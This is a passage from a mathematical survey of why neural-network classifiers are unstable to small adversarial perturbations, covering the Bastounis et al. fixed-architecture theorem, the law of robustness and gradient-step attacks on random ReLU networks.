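where a is a number between ½ and 1, and κ is between ¼ and ¾. Different values of a give different labellings, and different values of κ give different distributions, which is how the theorem comes to cover infinitely many of each. The second coordinate is 0 for odd k and a small number δ for even k. Any further coordinates are zero. The true label depends only on x₁: it is 1 if a/x₁, rounded up to a whole number, is odd, and 0 otherwise. This gives label 0 to the odd-numbered points and label 1 to the even-numbered ones.

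With a = 1, κ = ½ and δ = 0.001, the first four points are as follows.

| k | x₁ | x₂ | True label | x₂/δ | Network's answer after subtracting δ from x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, correct |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0, wrong |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, correct |
| 4 | 0.222 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0, wrong |

A network that computes max(0, x₂/δ) gives the right answer on every point of the infinite sequence. It needs only one unit, and a deeper architecture can pass the value from layer to layer because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. Every architecture therefore contains a perfectly accurate network for these data. But subtracting 0.001 from x₂ turns every 1 into a 0, even though the true labels do not depend on x₂. Changing x₂ by slightly more than δ/2 is enough.

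In the previous section's terms, x₂ is a fragile feature, although here it predicts the label perfectly. Bastounis and colleagues think the instability arises because a network succeeds by learning a feature that correlates with the label but is itself unstable.

### Why a small network cannot use the first coordinate instead

A network could avoid the problem by computing the label from x₁ without x₂. But the labels alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 along the x₁ line, and the predicted label of a ReLU network of fixed size can change only a limited number of times along a line.

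To see this, let t be the position along any straight line through the input space. Each unit in the first layer computes max(0, wt + b) for some numbers w and b, and the graph of this function bends at most once. The N₁ units together produce at most N₁ bends, which cut the line into at most N₁ + 1 segments. On each segment, everything that the second layer receives is linear in t, so each of its N₂ units adds at most one more bend there, and the segment splits into at most N₂ + 1 smaller ones. Continuing through the layers, the score along the line has at most

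P = (N₁+1)(N₂+1)⋯(N_{L−1}+1)

linear pieces. This is the product in the theorem's condition on the sample size.

Subtracting δ from the second coordinate of every even-numbered point puts all the points on the line x₂ = 0, with alternating labels. On a single linear piece, the score only rises, only falls or stays constant, so the answer changes at most once. The network therefore misclassifies at least one of any three neighbouring points on the same piece. A network with one hidden layer of nine units has at most 10 pieces. With 30 points, at least one piece contains three or more neighbouring points, so the network makes at least one error.

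If the network was accurate on the original points, subtracting δ caused all of its errors. They are all at even-numbered points, because the odd-numbered ones never moved.

The argument covers only one piece, so it understates the number of errors. Across the whole line, the network's answer changes at most P times, which divides the line into at most P + 1 stretches where the answer is constant. On each stretch about half of the alternating points are wrong, so t alternating points produce at least (t − P − 1)/2 errors. For 30 points and nine units (P = 10), this is 9.5, so at least 10 points are wrong. With the same network, 12 points are enough to force one error. As the number of points grows, the share of errors approaches one half, which is no better than guessing.

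This way of counting is older than the theorem. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used alternating labels on a line to show what a network gains from depth. Adding the outputs of units adds their numbers of pieces, whereas feeding one layer into the next can multiply them. He starts from a small network that computes a tent-shaped function, rising from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falling back to 0 at x = 1:

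m(x) = max(0, 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½)).

Applying m to its own output gives two tents, applying it again gives four, and 20 applications give a score with 2²⁰ pieces, a little over a million. That network has 40 layers and 60 units, and it correctly labels 2²⁰ evenly spaced alternating points. By the count above, a network with a single hidden layer would need more than a million units for the same task.

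The product in the theorem's condition therefore reflects how the number of pieces in a deep network can grow exponentially with depth. Because of this growth, a network reading x₁ does not always have to grow in proportion to the data. Telgarsky's deep network remains correct when inputs are perturbed by up to half the distance between neighbouring points, which is the most any classifier could achieve, and doubling the number of points takes only three more units. However, the points in the theorem are unevenly spaced, so this network does not fit them without changes.

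### A stable network that grows with the data

For any finite number of points, Bastounis and colleagues build a stable network that reads only x₁. It has one hidden layer and a separate "bump" for each point with label 1, made from four units. For the point at x₁ = 0.4 in the table, one such bump is

20 [ max(0, x₁ − 0.30) − max(0, x₁ − 0.35) − max(0, x₁ − 0.45) + max(0, x₁ − 0.50) ].

This bump is zero up to 0.30, rises to 1 at 0.35, stays there until 0.45, and is zero again from 0.50 onwards. It equals 1 at x₁ = 0.4 and 0 at the neighbouring points 0.286 and 0.667. The answer at 0.4 stays the same under any change in x₂ and any change in x₁ smaller than 0.075. Adding up one bump for each even-numbered point gives a network that is correct on all the points covered and has twice as many units as points.

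The bumps get narrower along the sequence. Point k lies about 1/(2k²) from the nearest place where the true label changes, so no classifier can be correct under larger changes of x₁ at that point. This distance is about 0.0005 at k = 30 and about 0.0000005 at k = 1,000.

The number of points to cover also grows quickly with the sample. Low-numbered points are by far the most common in the distribution, but very high numbers occasionally occur, and the proof allows k to be as large as Cn². In the smallest case the theorem covers for nine hidden units, worked out below, the stable network in the proof would have about 3 × 10²³ units. A smaller version would have bumps only at points that occur in the sample.

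Even without a stability requirement, a network may have to grow with the data. Kim and colleagues recount that merely fitting N arbitrarily labelled points takes a number of weights roughly proportional to √N (the next section covers such counts). The data in the theorem are special because their second coordinate contains the label, so an accurate network does not need to grow.

### How many points the theorem needs

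The forced errors above concern a list of points in which every label occurs in turn. Most of the proof deals with the repetitions and gaps in a random sample. Points 2j − 1 and 2j each have probability 0.19/j^(3/2), so the first two points make up 38% of a typical sample, but the probabilities fall slowly enough for new points to keep appearing. With high probability, a sample of m points contains at least 0.16 m^(2/3) distinct points, which gives the exponent 3/2 in the condition.

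The two points of each pair are equally likely, so odd and even numbers are well mixed in the sample. Except with very small probability, more than a fifth of neighbouring points in the sample have different labels. A sample that satisfies the condition has more than 6qP label changes along the line, so the network makes at least 2q errors once the points are moved to x₂ = 0. At least q of these errors are at points that need the same perturbation. For even-numbered points, this perturbation subtracts δ from the second coordinate. Odd-numbered points are already on the line, so the network is wrong at the point itself or right next to it.

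In the proof, the constant C is about 4 million. For nine hidden units and q = 1, the condition requires about 125 million points, and the conclusions then hold with a probability of only 68%. Raising this to 95% takes about 32 billion points. The proof's constants are loose, since 12 well-placed points are enough to cause an error, but the required number of points still depends steeply on the architecture. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, P is about a million and the condition requires 4 × 10¹⁵ points. MNIST has only 70,000 images, yet networks trained on it are also unstable, so the theorem cannot explain their instability.

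The number of failures the theorem guarantees is also small compared with the sample. With nine hidden units and a trillion points, q can be about 400. Because q grows only as the sample size to the power 2/3, the guaranteed share of failures shrinks as data accumulate. The true share in this example is much higher, as the next calculation shows.

### Does it rule out adversarial training and more data?

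Bastounis and colleagues conclude that neither adversarial training nor more training data will cure the instability. The theorem covers every network with the chosen architecture, however it was trained, so adversarial training can increase stability only by reducing accuracy. More data can make things worse. Both conclusions are correct for the problems in the theorem, but the effect can be much milder than they suggest.

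A network whose nine hidden units read only x₁ can label the first ten points correctly. One unit is active over the whole range and supplies a straight line, and the other eight supply one bend each, which is enough to give these ten points any scores. The network labels every later point 1, which is right for the even-numbered points and wrong for the odd-numbered ones. The first ten points carry 67% of the probability, and the network is wrong on half of the remaining 33%, so its error is 16%. An attacker cannot increase this error by changing x₂.

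The network that reads x₂/δ has a clean error of 0%. Its robust error is 100% if the attacker may change x₂ by δ in either direction. Adversarial training against such changes could therefore bring the robust error down from 100% to 16% without any change in the architecture, at the price of raising the clean error from 0% to 16%. With more units, the price falls:

| Hidden units, all reading x₁ | Points labelled correctly from the start of the sequence | Clean error, and error under any change of x₂ |
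|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 16% |
| 99 | 100 | 5.4% |
| 999 | 1,000 | 1.7% |

A network of fixed size can thus come as close as we like to being accurate and resistant to the attack in the proof if it is large enough, but it cannot reach zero error on an unlimited supply of points. This limit is much weaker than Bastounis and colleagues' claim that there is "no remedy within the standard DL framework".

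In the same calculation, the error for nine units that read x₁ stays at 16% however many examples there are, because the network has too few pieces to use them. Bastounis and colleagues point out that when the test set is a single point and the training set is very large, almost all the guaranteed failures occur on the training points. The network therefore errs next to labelled points it was trained on. More data do help if engineers also enlarge the network. They often know roughly how much data they have before they choose an architecture, and the theorem does not prevent them from choosing one large enough for that amount.

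### How small the perturbation is compared with the data

The distribution in the theorem depends on ε. To get a perturbation smaller than 0.002 in the ℓ∞ norm, the proof sets δ to 0.001, and getting one smaller than a millionth requires a new distribution with a smaller δ. The theorem therefore does not show that there is any single problem on which accurate networks are unstable to arbitrarily small perturbations. When δ is 0.001, for example, the network that uses x₂/δ is stable to any change in x₂ smaller than 0.0005.

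On these data, 0.001 is a large perturbation. From the 31st point on, neighbouring points are less than 0.001 apart in the first coordinate, and only the second coordinate keeps the classes 0.001 apart. An attacker who may change each coordinate by 0.001 can turn a point of one class into a point of the other. In the photographs Yang and colleagues measured, by contrast, the largest perturbation usually allowed was less than half the distance between differently labelled images.

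The network that reads x₂/δ is as stable as any classifier for the whole distribution can be by that earlier standard, which requires an input to keep its original label out to half the distance between the classes. It answers correctly for perturbations of up to δ/2, and beyond that the regions around points of opposite classes overlap. Bastounis and colleagues count it as unstable because their true labelling covers every input, including those that never occur in the data. If x₂ falls from 0.001 to 0 while x₁ stays the same, the labelling still assigns the input to class 1. A person who had seen only the data might well disagree, since every example with x₂ = 0 belongs to class 0.

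This matters more as the network grows. A network with 100 hidden units can label the first 101 points from x₁, so its unavoidable errors begin at the 102nd. There, the true label changes if x₁ moves by 0.00005. No classifier could be correct there under every perturbation of size 0.001, which is 20 times as large. A larger network can withstand all perturbations of size δ where the small network fails only if δ is smaller than about 1/(2P²). With a million pieces, that is 5 × 10⁻¹³.

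The theorem guarantees the larger network stability only within an even smaller radius. For nine hidden units and 125 million points, divided equally between training and testing, this radius, (Cn)⁻⁴, is about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰. The supposedly unstable network, with δ = 0.001, is also stable to perturbations of that size. The important difference is that the larger network's output does not depend on x₂, so the attack in the proof fails against it whatever the size of δ. This follows from the construction but is not in the theorem's statement.

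### What the proof leaves out

Bastounis and colleagues write that stable and accurate networks exist but that deep learning methods do not find them. For a fixed architecture and enough data, their theorem implies something simpler, which is that the architecture does not contain such a network. No training method could find it there, and the proof never mentions gradient descent. (The same paper has a second theorem, on whether any algorithm can compute certain networks that do exist, which a later section covers.)

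The theorem proves that the accurate but fragile network exists in the architecture and minimises the training loss, but not that training would produce it. With δ = 0.001, computing x₂/δ takes a weight of 1,000, or several smaller weights whose product is 1,000. Gradient descent from small random weights might first use x₁, which varies over a much wider range, and get some of the later points wrong. Settling this would take an argument about gradient descent, and sections below describe cases where researchers have found one.

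Bastounis and colleagues compare their result with the No-Free-Lunch theorem. In the form they discuss, that theorem states that for every learning algorithm there is a labelling and a distribution, chosen with that algorithm in mind, on which it fails. In their own theorem the problem is chosen first, and every fixed architecture fails on it, however it is trained. The learner in the No-Free-Lunch theorem fails because it has too few examples and does badly on new ones, whereas a network in their theorem can label all the test points correctly and still be unstable.

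They also describe their result as specific to deep learning, which is less convincing. The obstruction comes from a limit on the number of pieces, which other models share. Telgarsky notes that his count applies to decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree with a fixed number of questions divides a line into a fixed number of intervals, so it too will misclassify some points if the labels alternate enough times. One question about x₂ could also give the tree the right label, but an attacker could reverse the answer in the same way. The theorem is better understood as a limit on any model whose size stays fixed while the data become more intricate.

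### Stable and unstable networks of the same size

The theorem seems to have drawn no published rebuttal. The nearest thing to a reply is a 2023 paper partly by the same researchers, *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*. In it, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues construct problems for which one architecture contains both a stable and an unstable network, each with no errors on the training and test data. They conclude that the architecture "isn't necessarily the source of the instability".

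The networks take inputs with n coordinates, and their first hidden layer has at least 2n units. In the unstable network, two of these units respond to each coordinate, one when its value is above 1/√n and the other when it is below −1/√n. The network outputs 1 if none of these units responds, so its region for class 1 is a cube centred on zero. It is unstable because data lie exactly on the surface of the cube. A random perturbation keeps a corner point inside only if it moves every coordinate inwards, which has a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. With 20 coordinates, all but about one in a million random perturbations of a corner point change the output.

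In a sample of 10,000 points, the probability that at least 48% are unstable in this way is above 99.9%. One random perturbation is also likely to change the answer on many of these unstable points at once. For any m of them, it changes the answer on all m with a probability of at least 1 − m/2ⁿ.

A slightly larger cube solves the problem, because the same points then lie safely inside it. The network for the larger cube has the same architecture, and its weights can be arbitrarily close to those of the unstable one. This closeness is largely a matter of scale. Multiplying all the weights and constants in the first layer by a small positive number leaves the answers unchanged, because only the sign of the final score matters, but the change needed to move the walls of the cube shrinks by the same factor. For the same reason, limiting the size of the weights or the Lipschitz constant does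 not protect against this kind of instability.

The 2023 paper gives more reason for hope about adversarial training than the 2021 paper, but the two are consistent. In the 2021 construction, no network with the given architecture is both accurate and stable, so training on perturbed examples cannot produce one. In the 2023 construction, such a network exists, and perturbed examples would show which of the two networks is better. Bastounis, Gorban and their co-authors call adversarial training a potential remedy, but they warn that checking every point in a small ball around each example can be overwhelming in high dimensions.

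They also prove that a network can be stable around every training and test point and still be unstable at some new inputs, where an arbitrarily small change alters its answer. The probability of drawing such an input is small and falls exponentially with the dimension, so a tester would need exponentially many examples to be confident of finding one.

Almost any small random change alters the answer of the unstable network in this construction, whereas the trained image classifiers of the earlier sections withstand random noise much stronger than the adversarial perturbations that fool them. The cost function in the 2023 theorem depends only on the final answer, 0 or 1, so it is the same for a point on the boundary as for one far inside. The logistic loss, by contrast, keeps falling as a correct score grows, so gradient descent can reduce this loss by moving the boundary away from the data.

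## How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network's size also limits its stability on data much less contrived than the data in the previous section. Suppose the inputs are random points in many dimensions and some of the labels are wrong. A network of moderate size can fit every label, but only if its score changes steeply between nearby inputs. The Lipschitz constant L measures this steepness.

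### From one unit per point to a general law

In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) considered n random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, each labelled by a coin toss. A two-layer network can fit such data with about n/d units, one for every d points. They conjectured that any two-layer network with k units that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least a fixed multiple of √(n/k). The smallest networks that fit the data would then have a Lipschitz constant of at least order √d, and a smooth fit would need about n units, one for every point.

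With that many units, a smooth fit is easy to write down:

f(x) = 10y₁ max(0, x₁·x − 0.9) + … + 10yₙ max(0, xₙ·x − 0.9).

At the training point xᵢ, the inner product xᵢ·xᵢ is 1, so unit i contributes 10 × 0.1 × yᵢ = yᵢ. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly perpendicular, so every other unit outputs zero at xᵢ. No two units are active at the same input, which keeps the Lipschitz constant on the sphere at 10 or less.

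Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for almost any model with p adjustable parameters, including deep networks. Up to constants and logarithms, a model that fits n noisy labels in d dimensions has

L ≥ √(nd/p).

A two-layer network with k units has about kd weights, and substituting p = kd into √(nd/p) recovers √(n/k). For a model with 10 million parameters that fits the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, the formula gives √(153.6 million / 10 million) ≈ 3.9. With 50,000 parameters it gives √d ≈ 55, and lowering the result to 1 requires about 154 million parameters. Slightly more than nd parameters are also enough, because a model can store every training point with its label and place a smooth bump around each.

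### What the theorem assumes

The first assumption is label noise. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The best possible prediction from x is then 0.8 or −0.8, and its mean squared error, the noise level σ², is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The theorem applies to models whose training error is below σ² by some margin ε, and its full bound is (ε/σ)√(nd/p). For an exact fit, ε equals σ², so the bound becomes σ√(nd/p). This lowers the bound from 3.9 to 2.4 with 10% wrong labels, and to 0.8 with 1%.

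Without noise, the true labelling could itself be a smooth function with few parameters, so no such bound could hold. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a law for noiseless data would have to account for the training algorithm. They also point out that the law doesn't apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level.

Second, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, a form of the concentration of measure described earlier. For inputs of length about 1, it requires every function with Lipschitz constant L to stay close to its average:

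P[ |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ] ≤ 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. With d = 3,072 and L = c = 1, the chance of a deviation of 0.1 is less than one in two million. Uniform points on a sphere and normally distributed points satisfy the condition, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.

The third assumption limits the size of the parameters, which may grow no faster than a power of n and d.

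### Why few smooth functions can fit noise

The proof starts with one function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before the data are drawn. Each label is decided by a coin toss, so to fit the data the function must equal +1 at about half the points and −1 at the others. But its values cluster around their average, which cannot be close to both +1 and −1. So at least one of these values has a probability of only about e^(−d/L²) at a random point, and the chance of fitting all n points is about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.

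The chance that any of M such functions fits is at most M times the chance for a single function. This remains tiny unless log M is at least about nd/L². A model with p parameters can compute infinitely many functions, but rounding each parameter to one of, for example, 1,000 values leaves at most 1,000^p functions, and if the rounding is fine enough, every other function is close to one of these. So log M is p times a logarithmic factor, and solving p ≥ nd/L² for L gives the law. In the CIFAR-10 example with L = 1, a single function fits with probability e^(−154 million), so even with about e^(10 million) functions to choose from, the chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(−144 million).

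The limit on parameter size matters in the rounding step, because a single number with unlimited digits could encode a choice among all smooth functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network, with a very contrived activation function, that violates the law with one adjustable number. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the original conjecture for two-layer ReLU networks without the limit, up to a logarithmic factor. Each unit bends the score along a flat surface, and bends along different surfaces cannot cancel everywhere. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, no bend can change its slope by more than 2L, so one can rewrite the function with moderate weights.

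The bound weakens with depth because D × p replaces p for a network with D layers, unless the product of the layers' own Lipschitz bounds stays moderate. The weaker bound does not rule out the very small networks from the previous section, which fit N points with about √N weights but are extremely deep.

The isoperimetry assumption matters more. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any distribution on a bounded region, but its bound is only √(n/p), without the factor d. In the CIFAR-10 example that is 0.07, which is too weak to rule anything out. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) studies data with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. The original law still holds for such data when p times a logarithmic factor is at most 61n. For larger models the bound is weaker, and it requires only about n√d parameters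 for a smooth fit instead of about nd, which in the example is 2.8 million instead of 154 million.

### What the figure of 3.9 is worth

Peter's version has explicit constants. For an exact fit to coin-toss labels, they reduce the 3.9 by a factor of 512, to 0.008, even before the logarithm is included. Any function that goes from +1 to −1 between two typical points on the sphere, which are 1.41 apart, has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4. The law therefore describes how smoothness scales with size, but its proved constants are too weak to give a useful bound for a network of this size.

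If we take the 3.9 at face value anyway, a network with that Lipschitz constant and a score of 1 is guaranteed to be stable to perturbations a quarter as long as the input. Even a constant of 55, the figure for the smallest models, guarantees stability to perturbations 1.8% as long as the input. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks that Fawzi and colleagues attacked often failed when the perturbation was about 0.02% of the image's length. A shortage of parameters, as the law measures it, would explain very little of that fragility.

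The figure also depends on what we count as the dimension. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixel values, and Bubeck and Sellke expect this smaller "effective dimension" to replace d. They prove this when the data fill certain positively curved surfaces. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were 31, a hundredth of the number of pixel values, the 3.9 would fall to 0.39, and about 1.5 million parameters would be enough for a smooth fit.

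Bubeck and Sellke applied this reasoning to real data, in a discussion they call highly speculative. For the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, an effective dimension between 15 and 150 gives one to ten million parameters, roughly the size at which adversarially trained digit networks do well. For the 14 million photographs of ImageNet, they assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 values per image, which gives 10 to 100 billion parameters. Adversarially trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion, so Bubeck and Sellke suggested that stable ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would require only 560 million parameters, and some of those networks were already that large. They note that data confined to a small region behave as if their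 dimension were larger, so both estimates are uncertain.

### Smoothness is not the same as stability

As the first section explained, a score of size s with Lipschitz constant L guarantees a robust radius of at least s/L. L alone doesn't guarantee any radius, because rescaling the score changes L without changing the predicted labels. The law fixes the scale by requiring the score to match labels of +1 and −1, although a classifier only needs its score to have the right sign.

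For this reason, *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the classifier's decision boundary. Under similar assumptions about noise and isoperimetry, the paper proves that a classifier from a finite class can fit noisy labels only if this distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)), where p is now the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class. In the CIFAR-10 example, this bound is 0.26 of the input's length, ignoring constants. For infinite classes, such as networks with continuous weights, the bound applies instead to the average of |score|/L, which may be much smaller than the true distance.

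It can be smaller because L is the steepest slope anywhere, including in regions with no data. The network with one unit per point is a mild example. Its Lipschitz constant of 10 guarantees stability up to 0.1 around each training point, but the score keeps its sign up to 0.45 along the sphere. Beyond that distance the score is zero, so this smooth fit is as useless on new inputs as the small balls around training points in the first section.

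### Large models can still learn unstable fits

The law gives a lower bound on how steep any fit must be, so having more than nd parameters allows a smooth fit but doesn't guarantee one. A function class that contains the smooth bump function usually also contains much steeper functions that fit the same points. All of them have zero training loss, so which one the network learns depends on the training method.

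*Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) analyzes training in two simplified models. It defines sensitivity as the length of a new input times the length of the score's gradient at that input. In the first model, called random features, the first layer of a two-layer network keeps its random starting weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. Gradient descent on the squared error then reaches the fit with the smallest output weights. With noisy labels, the sensitivity of this fit grows at least as fast as the sixth root of n, the number of training examples, however many units the network has. The theorem requires the input dimension to be high relative to n, and the bound grows slowly, doubling when n increases 64-fold.

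The second model approximates a network whose first-layer weights move only slightly during training. It uses an even activation function, such as t², which takes the same value at t and −t. With enough units, the trained model's sensitivity is at most √(nd/p) times a logarithmic factor, so about nd parameters are sufficient. The theorem for random features covers activation functions with a non-zero average slope, such as tanh or a smoothed ReLU. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the choice between tanh and t² made a visible difference in both models.

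Training did find smooth fits in an experiment by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj. They trained two-layer networks on n random points with random labels and recorded the largest gradient across several random inputs. As the dimension d grew, this gradient stayed roughly constant for networks with n units but grew in proportion to √d for networks with 10n/d units, as the conjecture predicts.

### From training points to new inputs

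The law concerns training error, whereas a user cares about robust error on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between the two a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, give a partial answer for squared error. If a model has training error at most σ² − ε, a perturbation of length ρ can change its score by at most Lρ, so its robust training error is at most (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)². On new data no model has an error below the noise level σ². The gap between robust error on new data and on training data is therefore at least

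σ² − (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)²,

which is positive when Lρ < σ − √(σ² − ε).

With 10% wrong labels and an exact fit, the condition is Lρ < 0.6. For L = 3.9 and ρ = 0.05, the robust training error is at most 0.04 and the gap is at least 0.32. The gap comes from fitting wrong labels, and without any perturbation it is at least 0.36. The inequality therefore does not explain why robust error on new data so often exceeds clean error.

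More and colleagues also derive a lower bound on L for models with small robust loss, which depends on the perturbation size ε but not on the number of parameters. Ignoring constants, the bound requires ε to exceed n^(−1/d), which is 0.996 for CIFAR-10. Lowering that threshold to 0.1 would take 10^3072 examples. The paper reports no experiments.

Li and colleagues study robust error on new data directly, without label noise. To prove the exponential lower bound mentioned in the first section, they place points on a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates, with K values per coordinate, and assign labels to the grid positions in an arbitrary pattern. The last coordinate is slightly above ½ for one class and slightly below ½ for the other. A network can classify every point correctly by checking only the last coordinate, but an attacker can move that coordinate to exactly ½. A stable network must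 therefore determine the label from the grid position, which requires memorising the pattern.

There are K^(d−1) grid positions and so 2^(K^(d−1)) patterns. A network's VC dimension is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. If networks of some size can stably classify every pattern, a somewhat larger network has VC dimension at least K^(d−1). The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows only as a power of its number of weights, so the number of weights must be exponential in d. This holds even if a small robust error is allowed. For K = 5 and d = 784, the bound is of order 10^91 weights.

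This is a worst case over label patterns, most of which have no regularity that a network could use. Real images also occupy only a small part of the grid. For data on a k-dimensional surface, Li and colleagues prove that the necessary size is exponential in k instead of d, and that a size roughly exponential in k is enough. They cite evidence that MNIST digits have about ten dimensions. With k = 10, d = 784 and classes 0.02 apart, their lower bound is only about 6,000 weights, ignoring constants, which is fewer than ordinary digit networks have.

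### Parameters and linear pieces

The fixed-architecture theorem of Bastounis and colleagues measures a network's size by its number of linear pieces along a line, which can grow much faster than its number of parameters. A digit classifier with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has about 786,000 parameters and at most 1,001 pieces. Adding a second layer of 1,000 units raises the parameter count to 1.8 million and the maximum number of pieces to a million. The added layer lowers √(nd/p) by only a third, but it raises the number of data points the theorem requires by a factor of more than 30,000.

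For the larger network, that number is the 4 × 10¹⁵ from the previous section. By the law of robustness, ignoring constants, a fit with a Lipschitz constant of 2 is impossible beyond about 9,000 noisy examples. Neither theorem applies to the other's data, because the fixed-architecture theorem uses labels without noise and points that lie almost on a line, where the factor d would make no difference.

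For networks with one hidden layer, the two counts are nearly the same. Shmalo also proves a version of the law that replaces the number of units with the number of distinct surfaces along which the score bends. Along any line, the score has at most one more piece than there are such surfaces, so the number of surfaces limits both how often the answer can alternate and how smoothly the network can fit noise.

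## Instability in networks with random weights

A network large enough for a stable fit must still reach it by training, which starts from random weights. With these weights, the network is usually already unstable, so a small, well-chosen change to almost any input changes its classification. The proofs require no assumptions about the data, so they apply even where a stable classifier exists.

### A single step along the gradient

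Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the network

f(x) = (1/√k) [ a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + aₖ max(0, wₖ·x) ].

Each output weight a is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each entry of a weight vector w is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so w has length about 1. The input x has length √d, as it would if its d coordinates were all about 1 in size.

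Each w·x is then normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A unit outputs this number when it is positive and zero otherwise, so the square of its output averages ½. The cross terms in f(x)² average to zero because the signs are random, so f(x)² also averages ½. The score is therefore typically about 0.71 in size.

The gradient of the score is 1/√k times the sum of aw over the active units. About half of the k units are active, and their weight vectors have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, so the gradient's squared length is about (1/k)(k/2) = ½ and its length is again about 0.71.

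If the score is 0.71, a step of length 1 against the gradient brings it to about zero, and a slightly longer one changes its sign. A step of length 1 is 1.8% of the input's length for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and 0.26% for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. The score varies with the random weights, but a step of length 2 is enough to change its sign for about 95% of draws.

The score is small because this network has no bias terms, which makes f(x) equal to the inner product of the gradient and x. The gradient points in a random direction, nearly perpendicular to x, so only the small component of x along the gradient contributes to the score. An attacker who moves the input along the gradient changes the score by roughly the distance moved times the gradient's full length.

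### Why the gradient must stay nearly constant

This calculation assumes that the score is linear, and that assumption can fail. In the previous section's network, which has one unit per training point, the score drops steeply from 1 to 0 as an input moves against the gradient. The gradient then vanishes and the score stays at 0, so its sign does not change.

Bubeck and colleagues bound the error of this linear approximation. Let η be the change a gradient step would produce if the score were linear. The actual change differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient within the length of the step. For example, aiming to change a score of 0.71 by −1.4 takes a step of length 2. If the gradient changes by at most 15% within that distance, the final score lies between about −0.9 and −0.5, so the network's answer flips.

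In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only when units switch on or off. For a unit with weights w, an input x and a step δ of length 2 in 3,072 dimensions, w·δ is typically 0.036 in size, while w·x is around 1. Only the units with w·x very close to zero, about 1.1% of them, can switch. Together they change the gradient by about 0.11, or 15% of its length. This percentage is smaller in higher dimensions.

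That estimate is for a direction chosen independently of the weights, but the gradient depends on the weights. The proof therefore covers every direction at once, using a fine grid of points in the ball around x. The probability of a large change in the gradient at any one grid point is exponentially small in d. The number of grid points is exponential in d, but the probability is small enough that a large change is unlikely at any of them. The gradient of a ReLU network can still jump between grid points. But with high probability, at most 4d units switch on or off between a grid point and the points around it, and in a network with many more than d units, these are too few to change the gradient much.

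These steps in the proof limit the width k. Ignoring constants, k must be at least d log²d and at most exp(d^0.24), and the theorem's exact conditions can all hold only when the input has more than two million values. Much smaller networks are also unstable in practice. In experiments with random inputs, a gradient step flipped the output's sign in all 10,000 trials once d and k exceeded about 50, and the step size needed was about the same for all larger d and k.

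For ReLU units, Bubeck and colleagues note that one direction, the sum of aw over all the units, works for almost all inputs. The gradient at any particular input is the part of this sum that comes from the active half of the units, and it makes an angle of about 45° with the full sum. A step along the common direction therefore has to be only about 1.4 times as long as a step along the gradient to have the same effect.

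### Deeper and wider networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the earliest theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, for networks of constant depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. The perturbation is again of order ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor. Their proof requires only that the gradient never become short, not that it stay constant. A random matrix that maps many dimensions to few can produce an output in any direction from an input of modest length, even after inactive units have set many of its columns to zero. This keeps the gradient's length above a fixed constant throughout a ball around x. Because the gradient may change direction within the ball, the attack follows it continuously instead of taking one large step.

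They conjectured that the result holds even if the layers don't get narrower with depth. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved this for constant depth and a large range of widths. The proof requires the narrowest layer, including the input, to be wider than some power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. Under these conditions, one gradient step flips the sign of the network's output with probability 1 − δ, and the step's length relative to the input is at most a constant times √(log(1/δ)/d). That constant grows exponentially with the number of layers.

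Narrow layers make the proof difficult. A layer with few units has few random weights, so the probability of the proof's bounds failing at a grid point is not small enough to offset the number of points in a grid over all d input dimensions. Bartlett and colleagues therefore build a new grid at each layer that is narrower than all those before it. The image of the ball at that layer has at most as many dimensions as the layer has units, so a much smaller grid is enough.

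Some limit on depth is necessary. In a wide random ReLU network, the angle θ between two inputs becomes a new angle θ′ after each layer, with

cos θ′ = (sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ.

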